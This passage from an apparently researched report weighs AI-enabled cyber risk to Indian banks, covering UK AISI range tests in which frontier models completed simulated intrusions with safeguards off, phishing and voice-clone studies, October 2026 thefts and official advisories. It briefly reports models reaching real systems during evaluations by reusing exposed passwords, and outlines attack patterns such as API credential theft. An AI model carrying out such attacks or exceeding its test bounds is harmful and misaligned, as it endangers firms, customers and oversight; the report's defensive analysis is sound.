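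The Bank asked respondents to list, in their own words, the five risks that would have the greatest impact on the UK financial system if they materialised. It then asked which of the five would be hardest for the firm to manage and which were most likely to happen. Staff sorted the free-text answers into 26 categories. Separating impact, difficulty and likelihood avoids one of the ambiguities in the Indian ranking:

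| Share of firms citing the risk | Geopolitical risk | Cyberattack | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Among the five with the greatest impact | 95% | 82% | 32% |
| Among the three hardest to manage | 81% | 77% | 11% |

Cyberattack also ranked second for likelihood, with 56 per cent of firms naming it among their three most likely risks. The share of firms citing AI for its impact had risen from 20 per cent six months earlier and from zero in the first half of 2023.

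Cyber risk is a leading concern in both surveys. On AI-enabled attacks, the British results neither confirm nor contradict the Indian ones. The RBI's lenders ranked cyber risks against one another, while the British firms chose from every kind of risk to the financial system. British respondents who cited AI were notably worried about inflated share prices and job losses. The Bank also put each answer into only one category, so "cyberattacks using AI" would have counted under either cyberattack or AI, and the published totals don't show how many firms gave such an answer.

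Timing may matter too, because the British survey closed ten weeks before the RBI's first advisory. Perceptions of cyber risk had been broadly stable over the survey's recent rounds, but British firms might have answered differently in May.

Two other surveys from that spring suggest that results depend heavily on how a central bank frames its question. The Bank of Canada's *Financial system survey highlights 2026* (2026) reports that Canadian financial firms generally viewed AI less as a separate risk than as something that could worsen existing weaknesses. Respondents who think this way might put "AI-enabled attacks" first if a survey lists it, but write only "cyberattack" if asked to fill in a blank. The Central Bank of Malta surveyed 11 banks in April and May, mostly through their chief risk officers, according to its *Systemic Risk Perceptions of Maltese Banks*. Almost two-thirds named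 cybersecurity and operational factors as top risks, citing both more sophisticated attacks and reliance on third-party infrastructure, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Banks expect technology-driven risks to play an increasingly important role*. These are close to the top two risks in India, though the Maltese sample was very small.

The British firms had somewhat less reason to give flattering answers, because the main questions were about the whole financial system rather than their own defences. In the questionnaire for the previous round, the Bank of England (2025) asked respondents to be open, but it promised only to keep individual answers within the Bank, which also supervises the UK's banks.

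The Bank of England's survey has no question like the RBI's about preparedness for AI-enabled attacks, so it cannot show whether Indian lenders are better or worse prepared than British firms. The Bank plans to examine readiness more directly in 2027, when its operational resilience stress test will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). How much more the Bank learns from the test than from a survey will depend on whether firms have to demonstrate that they can restore a service or only describe how they would.

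## Tests of what AI can do for an attacker

Jain's claim that AI helps attackers is easier to test than a bank's readiness, because researchers can give a model a target and see whether it breaks in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, does this with simulated company networks. Other researchers have tested whether people fall for AI-written emails and cloned voices.

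### How AISI tests a model on a simulated network

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls "cyber ranges", consist of virtual computers connected as they would be in a company. AISI gives the model a starting point and a goal, then leaves it to work alone. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses what to try next, often for many hours.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model starts with access to the network and a set of standard security-testing tools. The full attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

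AISI limits each run to a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million. Models tend to get further with more tokens, and some were still making progress when they reached the limit, so a failed run shows only that the model did not succeed with the tokens it had.

A model may take a different route each time, so AISI repeats the test and reports both the share of runs that reached the end and the average number of steps completed. A model that always completed 31 steps but never the last would have a success rate of zero, even though a real company attacked to that point would already be in serious trouble.

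The range tests measure what a model can do alone. Because they do not compare human attackers working with and without AI, they cannot measure how much a model adds to a skilled criminal's abilities.

### Results from April to December 2026

The table gives the number of runs in which each model completed the whole attack, by the month in which AISI's results came out.

| Results | Model | Range | Runs solved |
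| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April–May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
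| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the RBI's April advisory, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which test one skill at a time. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

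The network in the April test was an easy target. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 runs. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. However, AISI described both ranges as small, undefended networks that the attacker could already access.

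With only ten runs each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The spring results are good evidence that models could sometimes complete a long attack alone, but weak evidence about which model was better.

#### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The model's goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the company's network. AISI had deliberately left a way in for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but did not do so in this one. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

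Both of OpenAI's Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. These results are much more consistent than those from the spring. A model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would have about a 7 per cent chance of succeeding in 12 runs out of 12.

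GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs cover only the use of the model. A thief would also have to pay for things like mule accounts and false identities.

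AISI tested the models under conditions that a criminal would not normally have:

- It switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff watching it and nobody, human or AI, responding to alerts.
- A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.

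The mistake matters because breaking in from outside is a large part of many attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login details but were in much the same position as an intruder who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of the range. Until then, the 12 successes are better evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can move through a protected network than that it can break into one.

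The models' work after that is still impressive. They formed and tested hypotheses about how the systems worked, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Jain's speech emphasised that AI lets attackers do familiar things at greater scale. In the December test, the models went further than that by finding attack routes that nobody had planned.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. They fit the second criterion much better than the first, because Zero Energy was one simulated network rather than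 many real systems.

### Experiments on deceiving people

Zero Energy had no real employees, so a model could not get in by tricking one. Jain expected AI to help attackers largely by tricking employees, and testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. One group received ordinary phishing emails with no personal touches, and human experts wrote the emails for another. For the third group, an AI system searched for public information about each person and wrote the message by itself. The last group's emails came from the same kind of system with a person checking its work. The researchers counted how many people clicked on the link:

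| Emails | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI system's emails got four and a half times as many clicks as the ordinary ones, but did no better than the experts'. The advantage for a criminal is therefore mostly that software can research thousands of targets in a day, far more than an expert can. This supports Jain's point about personalising messages to many people at once.

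The groups averaged only about 25 people, so the true share for the AI emails could be 20 points higher or lower. The gap between 12 and 54 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study cannot show that AI and human experts are exactly equal. It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old models, and newer ones may write better emails. But clicking on a link is only the first stage of a theft, and some people who clicked might have stopped when a page asked for their password.

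The size of the benefit also depends on what the attacker wants. If a criminal sends ordinary phishing emails to 25 bank employees, each with a 12 per cent chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is already about 96 per cent, so personalised messages add little. They help much more when the criminal needs one particular person, such as the officer who approves large transfers, because they raise the chance of that person clicking from 12 to 54 per cent.

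In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested how well people detect cloned voices. When participants compared a cloned voice with a recording of the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified AI-generated voices about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

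A bank employee on the phone might do better or worse than the participants. The employee can ask questions and may know the real speaker's habits, while the participants could only listen to a recording. But the participants knew that some voices were fake, and an employee who gets a call from the managing director usually has no such warning. Either way, it isn't sensible to rely on hearing. A rule that staff must call back on a known number works as well against a perfect clone as against a bad one, provided they follow it when the caller is angry and in a hurry.

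Neither experiment took place inside a bank, and volunteers lost nothing if they clicked a link or misjudged a recording. The studies give good reason to believe that AI makes deception cheaper and harder to notice, but they can't be used to estimate how much money Indian banks or their customers will lose.

### What carries over to a bank

A bank has at least three protections that could change the outcome of an attack like those in AISI's tests: people who monitor its systems, separated networks and payment limits. The tests give much more information about some of these than others.

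#### Monitoring staff

No range in the table had a security team, so the results don't show whether the models would have been caught. A slow attack would give the bank more time to notice it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, an attack that began at six in the evening would finish at about 9:24 the next morning. A team working through the night would have many chances to catch it, but a team that went home at six would return with less than half an hour left.

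Speed of response matters as well as detection. The lenders in the RBI's survey said they contained most incidents within 24 hours. If that time is counted from when the attacker entered, a bank could contain an incident within 24 hours and still be too late to stop the median run.

A separate test suggests that avoiding detection is a weak point for these models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, reports that the model had an average success rate of 100 per cent on the firm's network attack tasks but 52 per cent on evasion, barely better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Irregular did not run this comparison on GPT-6.2 Astra. A criminal who fails to stay hidden half the time may also still try several banks.

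Having monitoring staff also does not guarantee that an organisation will detect an attack. Testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gained high-level control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate for banks, but the results show that a bank needs to test its security team, which the RBI asks for in its advisory through drills and red teams.

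#### Separated networks

Zero Energy did test network separation to some extent. It had three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research, and the models reached the research part every time. The set-up mistake makes this result less informative about the outer defences, but the test still resembles the situation the RBI wants banks to assume, in which an intruder is already inside. Dividing a bank's network may not be enough to keep a capable model away from its payment system.

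A bank may divide its networks more strictly, though. It could keep its payment system on a network that office computers cannot reach, and allow changes only from a few supervised machines. That would be harder to attack if the bank built it correctly, but even careful specialists can get this wrong. AISI's specialists designed and reviewed the network in Zero Energy carefully and still made a mistake that opened part of it.

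#### Payment limits

The tests provide almost no evidence about whether an attacker could steal money. The models had to gain control of computers, and none of the ranges contained accounts to steal from or a payment system that could block a transfer.

Suppose a bank limits transfers to ₹5 lakh (₹500,000) per account per day. An intruder who wants ₹10 crore (₹100 million) in one day must use at least 200 accounts, which gives the bank many more chances to notice. The intruder might try to remove the limit instead. If one administrator can both change the limit and release the payments, an intruder who controls that administrator's account can do both too. The limit gives much stronger protection if a second person must approve changes on a separate system, or if the payment network enforces its own limit.

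Limits like these don't protect customer records. An attacker can copy the records, or shut down the bank's services and demand money, without making a transfer. Jain's concern about customers losing access to their money therefore applies even to a bank where large thefts are very difficult.

### Whether the tests overstate the danger

The December results may overstate the danger, mainly because many of the conditions favoured the attacker at once. In addition to the lack of staff and the set-up mistake, AISI had turned off a Windows protection for stored login details because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Irregular's results also support this view, since GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. The two findings can both be right, because "hardened" has no standard definition and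 AISI's mistake made its network less secure than it had intended.

Safeguards are another obstacle for ordinary criminals. OpenAI reports that in tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent is not negligible, because a criminal could keep rephrasing a refused request. But a long attack requires the model to comply repeatedly, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would give OpenAI's monitoring a lot of material. OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security users, and monitors them too.

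Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics also accused Anthropic of exaggerating in the earlier claims about Mythos Preview, noting that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it doesn't show that the capability is harmless, because a second model with the same dangerous ability does not reduce the danger.

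A better argument for the sceptics is that attackers were lagging behind what models could do in tests. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders. But Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that while software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

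That argument was weaker by late November, when the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, not doing the kind of original research that the Astra models did for AISI. Quick patching and good access controls therefore still worked against the attacks the NCSC had seen.

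### Whether the tests understate it

Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a human directing the model could improve on it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A criminal gang would have little reason to leave the model alone for 15 hours, and if the model got stuck, someone could suggest a different target or supply a stolen password.

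The models also lacked internet access in December. According to OpenAI, AISI had deliberately allowed it in some earlier range tests so that models could find their own tools. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These accidents are poor evidence of how models would perform against well-defended banks, but they show that models' abilities extend beyond simulations.

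Zero Energy's simulated network was also unusually simple. It was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems that are risky to replace. An attacker might take longer to get through a real bank's network because there is more to search, but a bigger network also has more ways in. Small Indian banks that run software their vendors no longer support may well be easier targets than Zero Energy.

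The absence of people probably matters more. The range tests mostly gave the model access at the start, and the phishing experiment stopped when someone clicked. In a real attack, one AI system could write the email that gets an employee's password, and another could use the password to explore the network. The results don't show how often this combination would work, because each stage adds a chance of failure and the bank might spot either one.

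Safeguards on the best models also do not protect a bank from every attacker. The NCSC attributed attackers' falling costs partly to cheap, capable open models, which criminals can run without the developer monitoring them, and to illegal resale of access to commercial models. Even if no criminal can use GPT-6.2 Astra as AISI did, the test is a warning of what attackers may be able to do once models they control have similar abilities.

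How long that will take is uncertain, but AISI's forecasts have been too low. It spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published on the day the results came out, argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. That seems right for a bank with slow patching and no night shift, even after allowing for the test's favourable conditions. A bank with strict separation, independent payment limits and a security team that has caught realistic intruders in drills probably faces a much lower risk of a large theft than 12 successes out of 12 would suggest.

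## Recorded attacks on Indian banks

In October 2026 thieves stole money from several Indian financial firms by sending false payment instructions. In at least one case they sent them through the API that lenders use to instruct a bank to pay out loans. The firms and the police have published much less about how the thefts happened than AISI did about its laboratory tests, and almost nothing about what part AI played.

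It matters whether a report counts attempted attacks, successful intrusions or money lost. The largest numbers usually count attempts.

### The RBI's count of blocked attempts

The RBI counted 19 million attempted attacks on its website in April–June 2025, 31 million in July–September and 61 million in October–December. P. Vasudevan, an RBI executive director, gave these figures and said the RBI had blocked every attempt (Chaubey, 2026, *RBI Thwarts Over 61 Million Cyberattack Attempts in Q3 FY26*).

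The last figure equals nearly eight attempts a second, so software must have made most of them. Chaubey does not explain what the RBI counts as one attempt. If a program tries 10,000 passwords on a login page, a security system could log 10,000 attempts or just one. The count could therefore triple because there are three times as many attackers, because one attacker's program sends more traffic, or because a new filter logs more of the same traffic. Chaubey adds that the RBI has been using AI to monitor incoming traffic and detect unusual patterns, which might have raised the number.

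Even an accurate count of the attempts the RBI recognises would be a poor measure of danger, because the worst attacks are the ones it doesn't recognise. A thief who sends a payment instruction with a stolen but valid password may not add to the count, while a harmless scan of the website could add thousands. The lack of any known breach is more reassuring, but it concerns the RBI's website, not the banks it supervises.

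The figures also don't distinguish AI from the scanning programs that criminals have used for decades, and they end in December 2025, months before the first of AISI's results.

### The October thefts

VK Venture, a financial technology firm in Navi Mumbai, found on 2 October that someone had made 57 unauthorised transfers within 94 minutes. It noticed because its payments to retailers had stopped going through, according to *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud* (Assainar, 2026). Police were still examining how the thieves had got into the firm's transaction system.

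On 8 and 9 October, two non-bank lenders in Mumbai lost money from accounts they held at ICICI Bank. According to a police complaint seen by Reuters, hackers had compromised the API link that carries instructions to pay out loans (*RBI steps up scrutiny of banks' cyber defences amid rising AI-led attacks*, Reuters in Business Standard, 2026). Lenders use such links to send many payments quickly without an employee typing each one, and a thief who gains access can do the same.

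The next victim was Central Bank of India, a commercial bank despite its name. Money left its settlement account at the RBI, which it uses to pay other banks. There were six unauthorised transfers on Thursday 15 October, 88 on Friday and 93 on Saturday, to accounts at 36 banks, according to Apraj (2026), in *Central Bank Of India Reports ₹13.96 Crore Fraud Involving RBI Settlement Account*. The bank found no matching entries in its branch records, digital banking platforms or core banking system.

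Police are examining suspected unauthorised access to the messaging system that carries payment instructions. An RBI subsidiary operates that system's central server, so it is not yet clear whether the weakness was in the bank, the subsidiary or the connection between them.

Niyogin Fintech lost money through its portal at AU Small Finance Bank and discovered the theft in a reconciliation audit, according to *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm's Network, Divert ₹5.23 Crore* (Apraj, 2026).

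| Who lost the money | Transfers | Loss | Average transfer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VK Venture | 57 | ₹1.98 crore | ₹3.5 lakh | Assainar |
| Two Mumbai lenders | More than 700 | About $2 million | Under $3,000 | Business Standard |
| Central Bank of India | 187 | ₹13.96 crore | ₹7.5 lakh | Apraj |
| Niyogin Fintech | 21 | ₹5.23 crore | ₹24.9 lakh | Apraj |

Only one of these victims is a bank. In the Mumbai lenders' cases, and probably in Niyogin's, a bank held the victim's account and followed instructions that seemed to come from the victim, so lists of "banks attacked" are hard to interpret. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) lists AU Small Finance Bank, State Bank of India (SBI) and the microfinance lender Spandana Sphoorty among the lenders that suffered cyberattacks in October. If AU is on the list because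 of the Niyogin theft, the thieves may never have broken into the bank.

Thieves exploited a technical vulnerability in a payments bank headquartered in Navi Mumbai and moved ₹1.56 crore out of 215 customers' accounts, Assainar reported in another article, *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud*. The bank refunded the customers and bore the loss.

#### The SBI leak

SBI, India's largest lender, lost data but no money. It told the stock exchange on 21 October that about 375,000 records had appeared on the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers and search engines can't reach), 3,897 of which contained personal information such as names, addresses and dates of birth. The Defence Cyber Agency, the national cyber emergency team (CERT-In) and SBI's threat intelligence provider had alerted the bank earlier that week, according to IANS's *SBI data breach* (2026).

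Reuters described the leaked data as belonging to 3,900 customers, but SBI has not confirmed how many customers the records cover, according to EconoTimes' *Rights Group Asks State Bank of India to Notify Customers* (2026). One customer could have several records. SBI was still investigating where the data came from and whether it was authentic and complete. Although the exposure is confirmed, there is no confirmation that anyone entered SBI's core banking system. Some of the data related to loan enquiries, so it could have leaked from a sales system or an outside firm instead.

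#### How much is confirmed

The losses in the table are probably about right, because a firm can work out how much money is missing from its account. How the thieves got in is much less certain, because the descriptions come largely from victims' complaints to the police, who had not finished investigating.

On 29 October 2026, the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that small non-bank lenders had lost more than ₹300 crore to Chinese hackers. Even at ₹100 to the dollar, the four thefts in the table total only about ₹41 crore, and a third of that was stolen from a bank, not a non-bank lender. The newspaper's figure could still be right, since firms have good reason to keep thefts quiet, but most of the losses would have to come from cases nobody has named.

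Any total for "digital fraud" also depends on what it includes. Piramal Finance, a non-bank lender, reported losing ₹4.03 crore in February through 147 online loan applications that it suspected contained forged documents (Kharade, 2026, *Piramal Finance Allegedly Duped Of ₹4.03 Crore*). The fraud took place online but required no hacking, and securing the company's APIs would not have prevented it. A statistician could reasonably count it as either digital fraud or loan fraud.

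### What the RBI asked of banks in October

Reuters reported on 30 October that the RBI had held a series of meetings with banks, citing three unnamed people familiar with the matter. The RBI made three demands:

- Banks should look for weaknesses in the APIs that connect them to non-bank lenders and fintech firms.
- They should prove that they comply with existing rules.
- They should give details of how prepared they are for AI-related risks.

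The RBI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. VCCircle published the same Reuters story, so it does not independently confirm the account. Reuters called the meetings "recent" without giving dates, and some may have taken place before the Central Bank of India theft.

A consultant to large banks told Reuters that the RBI was pushing for stronger implementation because banks were slow to carry out its existing directives. That is a plausible reason to ask for proof, since a bank could have told the RBI in its June gap assessment that it planned to review its APIs and still have fixed none of the weaknesses by October.

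The demand about APIs closely fits the ICICI case. But a bank can check only its own end of an API connection, and another source said hackers see smaller lenders, non-bank lenders and their vendors as "softer targets". If thieves steal a lender's credentials from the lender's own server, the bank's API may work as designed and still pay them. The bank would need to question technically valid instructions that look unusual, such as a sudden 400 payments from a lender that normally pays out 30 loans a day.

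### The November warnings

On 4 November, two public bodies, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) and CERT-In, warned financial firms about AI-driven attacks. I4C comes under the Home Ministry (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*). It warned banks, non-bank lenders and fintech firms about a trend it had noticed together with CERT-In. CERT-In published its own advisory that day about a group it calls Crafty Falcon.

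#### The pattern

I4C described a theft in four stages. The attackers get in through unpatched or badly configured servers that face the internet, including systems that receive customers' complaints. They then target the automated systems and APIs that pay out money. They send the money to mule accounts at several banks, and finally delete records to hinder the investigation. I4C said AI agents let the attackers do this "at machine speed", and that individual cases involved several crore, according to Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*.

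CERT-In said in its advisory that Crafty Falcon often enters through test systems, which firms use to try out software before customers see it. If the test and live systems share passwords or a network connection, an intruder can move from one to the other. Before a large theft, the group may send a payment of ₹1 to check that the route works. It prefers weekends, holidays and other times when few people are watching, according to Poireault (2026), in *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector*.

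Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) reported that the advisory updated a warning of 9 October and that some of the firms that had received an earlier warning were attacked again. CERT-In blamed "incomplete remediation". For example, a lender might shut down the test server that an intruder came in through but not change the payment API password that the intruder had already copied. The intruder could then use the password to get back in.

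#### The safeguards

I4C's recommendations, which Webindia123's *14C warns Banks, NBFCs of AI-powered Cyberattacks* (2026) lists in full, mostly concern payments:

- Keep a complete list of payment APIs, and switch off old, unused and test ones.
- Set limits per transaction and per day, verify who is receiving the money, and watch for unusual speed.
- Watch for sudden changes in payment descriptions, recipients or volumes, and for failed API logins from unapproved internet addresses.
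- Release money only after every earlier step, such as identity checks and loan approval, is complete.
- Strengthen the systems that customers use to complain, and review the network so that an intruder can't move through it.
- Get the security, IT and transaction-monitoring teams to work together.
- Run authorised attacks at machine speed, and measure how quickly security staff and payment controls respond.

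CERT-In also recommended tighter control over who can run commands on a firm's cloud systems, and round-the-clock monitoring with more staff and more sensitive alerts at weekends and on holidays.

Some of these measures would probably have helped in the October cases. VK Venture's average stolen transfer was about ₹3.5 lakh. A daily limit of ₹50 lakh would have stopped the thieves after roughly 14 transfers of that size, saving the firm about ₹1.5 crore. However, a firm that legitimately pays retailers more than ₹50 lakh a day would need a higher limit to avoid blocking its own payments, and would have to accept a larger possible loss.

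Prompt reconciliation might have helped Central Bank of India even more. Only six of the 187 transfers took place on the first day. If the bank had compared its settlement account with its own records that evening and spotted the difference, it might have prevented the other 181.

Checking that earlier steps are complete works less well if attackers can change the records. On 20 November CERT-In described cases outside the financial sector in which attackers altered business records or approval relationships and then let the normal payment process send the money. Its *Advisories* told organisations to verify the underlying records and the authority for a payment as well as the payment request. For a bank, that could mean checking a new payee against a copy of the approval that the payment system's administrators cannot edit.

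### How investigators infer that AI was used

Investigators can rarely examine an attacker's computer. They usually have to infer what the attacker did from traces left on the victim's systems, such as commands, scripts and login times.

According to Poireault, CERT-In linked Crafty Falcon to AI for two main reasons. It observed the attackers using AI hacking tools against the victims, including ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn. The attackers also produced many custom scripts and refined near-identical versions in rapid succession, which is consistent with AI-written code.

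The tools are better evidence than the scripts, because a programmer can produce many similar versions of a script from a template without AI. If investigators find traces of ARTEX on a lender's server, somebody very probably ran it there, but the traces don't establish how much the AI contributed. A person might use the tool to find an exposed test server, then steal the password and send the payments by hand.

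Speed alone is even weaker evidence of AI. VK Venture's 57 transfers in 94 minutes averaged one every 99 seconds. A short ordinary program could easily manage that, and so could a person with a prepared list. The ICICI link was built for fast automatic payments, so the thieves didn't need AI to send 700 of them. Central Bank of India's busiest day had 93 transfers, or about one every 15 minutes.

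Victims and officials may also have reasons to favour an AI explanation. It is less embarrassing for a firm to say that an autonomous AI attacked it than that it left a test server open with the live system's password on it, though both could be true.

#### From "possibly" to "AI-driven"

CERT-In's statements became firmer over the autumn. On 9 October it said hackers were stealing API credentials, "possibly" with AI-assisted tools, according to Reuters. By 4 November it was naming the tools and calling the threat "active and ongoing", according to CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026). The change is consistent with CERT-In having examined more victims' systems in between.

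The news reports sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. In its 20 November advisory, CERT-In treated altered payment records and AI-driven intrusions as separate findings, and said the intrusion finding came from "separate threat-hunting activities". Its account of the payment fraud doesn't mention AI. The next day, IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) combined the two and reported that criminals were using AI tools to manipulate payment workflows. A reader would reasonably conclude that AI had caused the thefts, which CERT-In had not said.

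On 26 April, the day before the RBI's first advisory, CERT-In warned that frontier models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 could find vulnerabilities and carry out multi-stage attacks without human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The warning came months before the October thefts and described the models' abilities, not a recorded attack.

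The claim that the hackers were Chinese has a similar weakness. InternetUA's *Хакери атакували індійські фінансові установи за допомогою китайського ШІ* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that researchers link at least two of the tools to China, but that anyone could get them online and CERT-In did not allege that a state had coordinated the attacks. The security firm CrowdStrike found that hackers had also used ARTEX against South Korean banks since late September. This makes it more believable that criminals would use the tool on Indian lenders, but because ARTEX is publicly available, its use in both countries is weak evidence that the same hackers were responsible.

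#### Which cases have good evidence

The Crafty Falcon campaign has the strongest evidence of AI use, because CERT-In identified specific tools. But CERT-In didn't name victims or report losses, so outsiders can't tell which of the October thefts, if any, were part of the campaign. The ICICI hackers used a payment API, which is similar to what CERT-In described, but they struck on a Thursday and a Friday, which doesn't match the group's preferred timing. VK Venture found its losses on 2 October, a national holiday, which does match, but most other thieves prefer such timing too.

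The published accounts of the four thefts in the table and of the SBI leak include no direct evidence that the attackers used AI. They could still have used it without leaving evidence, especially if they deleted their records as I4C described.

Much better evidence is possible. InternetUA also describes an autumn campaign in which an attacker broke into the websites of more than 100 companies in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Researchers identified the platform (Cairn) and the AI it worked with (DeepSeek models and Claude Code), and estimated that the whole operation cost about $5,000. Investigators can usually get such details only from the attacker's server or accounts, or from the company that supplies the model. Police in the Indian cases could look for similar records.

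Even then, it would be hard to know whether the thefts would have failed without AI. A competent human intruder could exploit the weaknesses that I4C and CERT-In described, such as unpatched servers, shared passwords and forgotten test systems. AI may have helped the attackers most by letting them try more firms and return sooner to those that had fixed only part of the problem.

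## AI defences in use at banks

MuleHunter, an AI tool built by an RBI subsidiary, looks for bank accounts used to receive stolen money, like those the October thieves needed. Twenty-six banks were using it by the end of March 2026. It is probably the best-documented AI defence in Indian banking, although almost everything published about its results comes from RBI officials.

### How a model scores an account

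A fraud model estimates how closely a payment or an account resembles past fraud. Suppose a shop assistant opened a savings account 14 months ago, and for a year it received one salary payment a month. This week 31 strangers paid into it, and most of the money left within ten minutes.

The bank first turns this history into numbers called features, which might include the account's age, the number of new senders this week and how long money usually stays in the account. MuleHunter's developers studied 19 patterns of mule-account activity with several banks, according to NDTV. Ashoka University's *Financial Mule Detection* describes a project that involves one of India's largest private lenders and also uses demographic and credit bureau data.

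The model also needs past accounts labelled as "mule" or "legitimate". These labels can come from a bank's own investigations or from the police. The police cybercrime centre I4C will share identifiers from its registry of suspects to strengthen MuleHunter and similar systems, under an agreement reported in The Hitavada's *MoU signed to curb mule accounts*.

Account labels are often wrong, which Ashoka University lists as one of the three main difficulties of its project. A mule account that nobody has caught is labelled "legitimate" in the data. If investigators mostly looked at new accounts in the past, the model may learn to flag new accounts and miss old ones that criminals have rented from their owners.

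During training, a computer adjusts how much each feature counts until accounts labelled as mules tend to score high and the others low. The bank should then test the model on accounts it has not seen, preferably more recent ones, because criminals change their methods.

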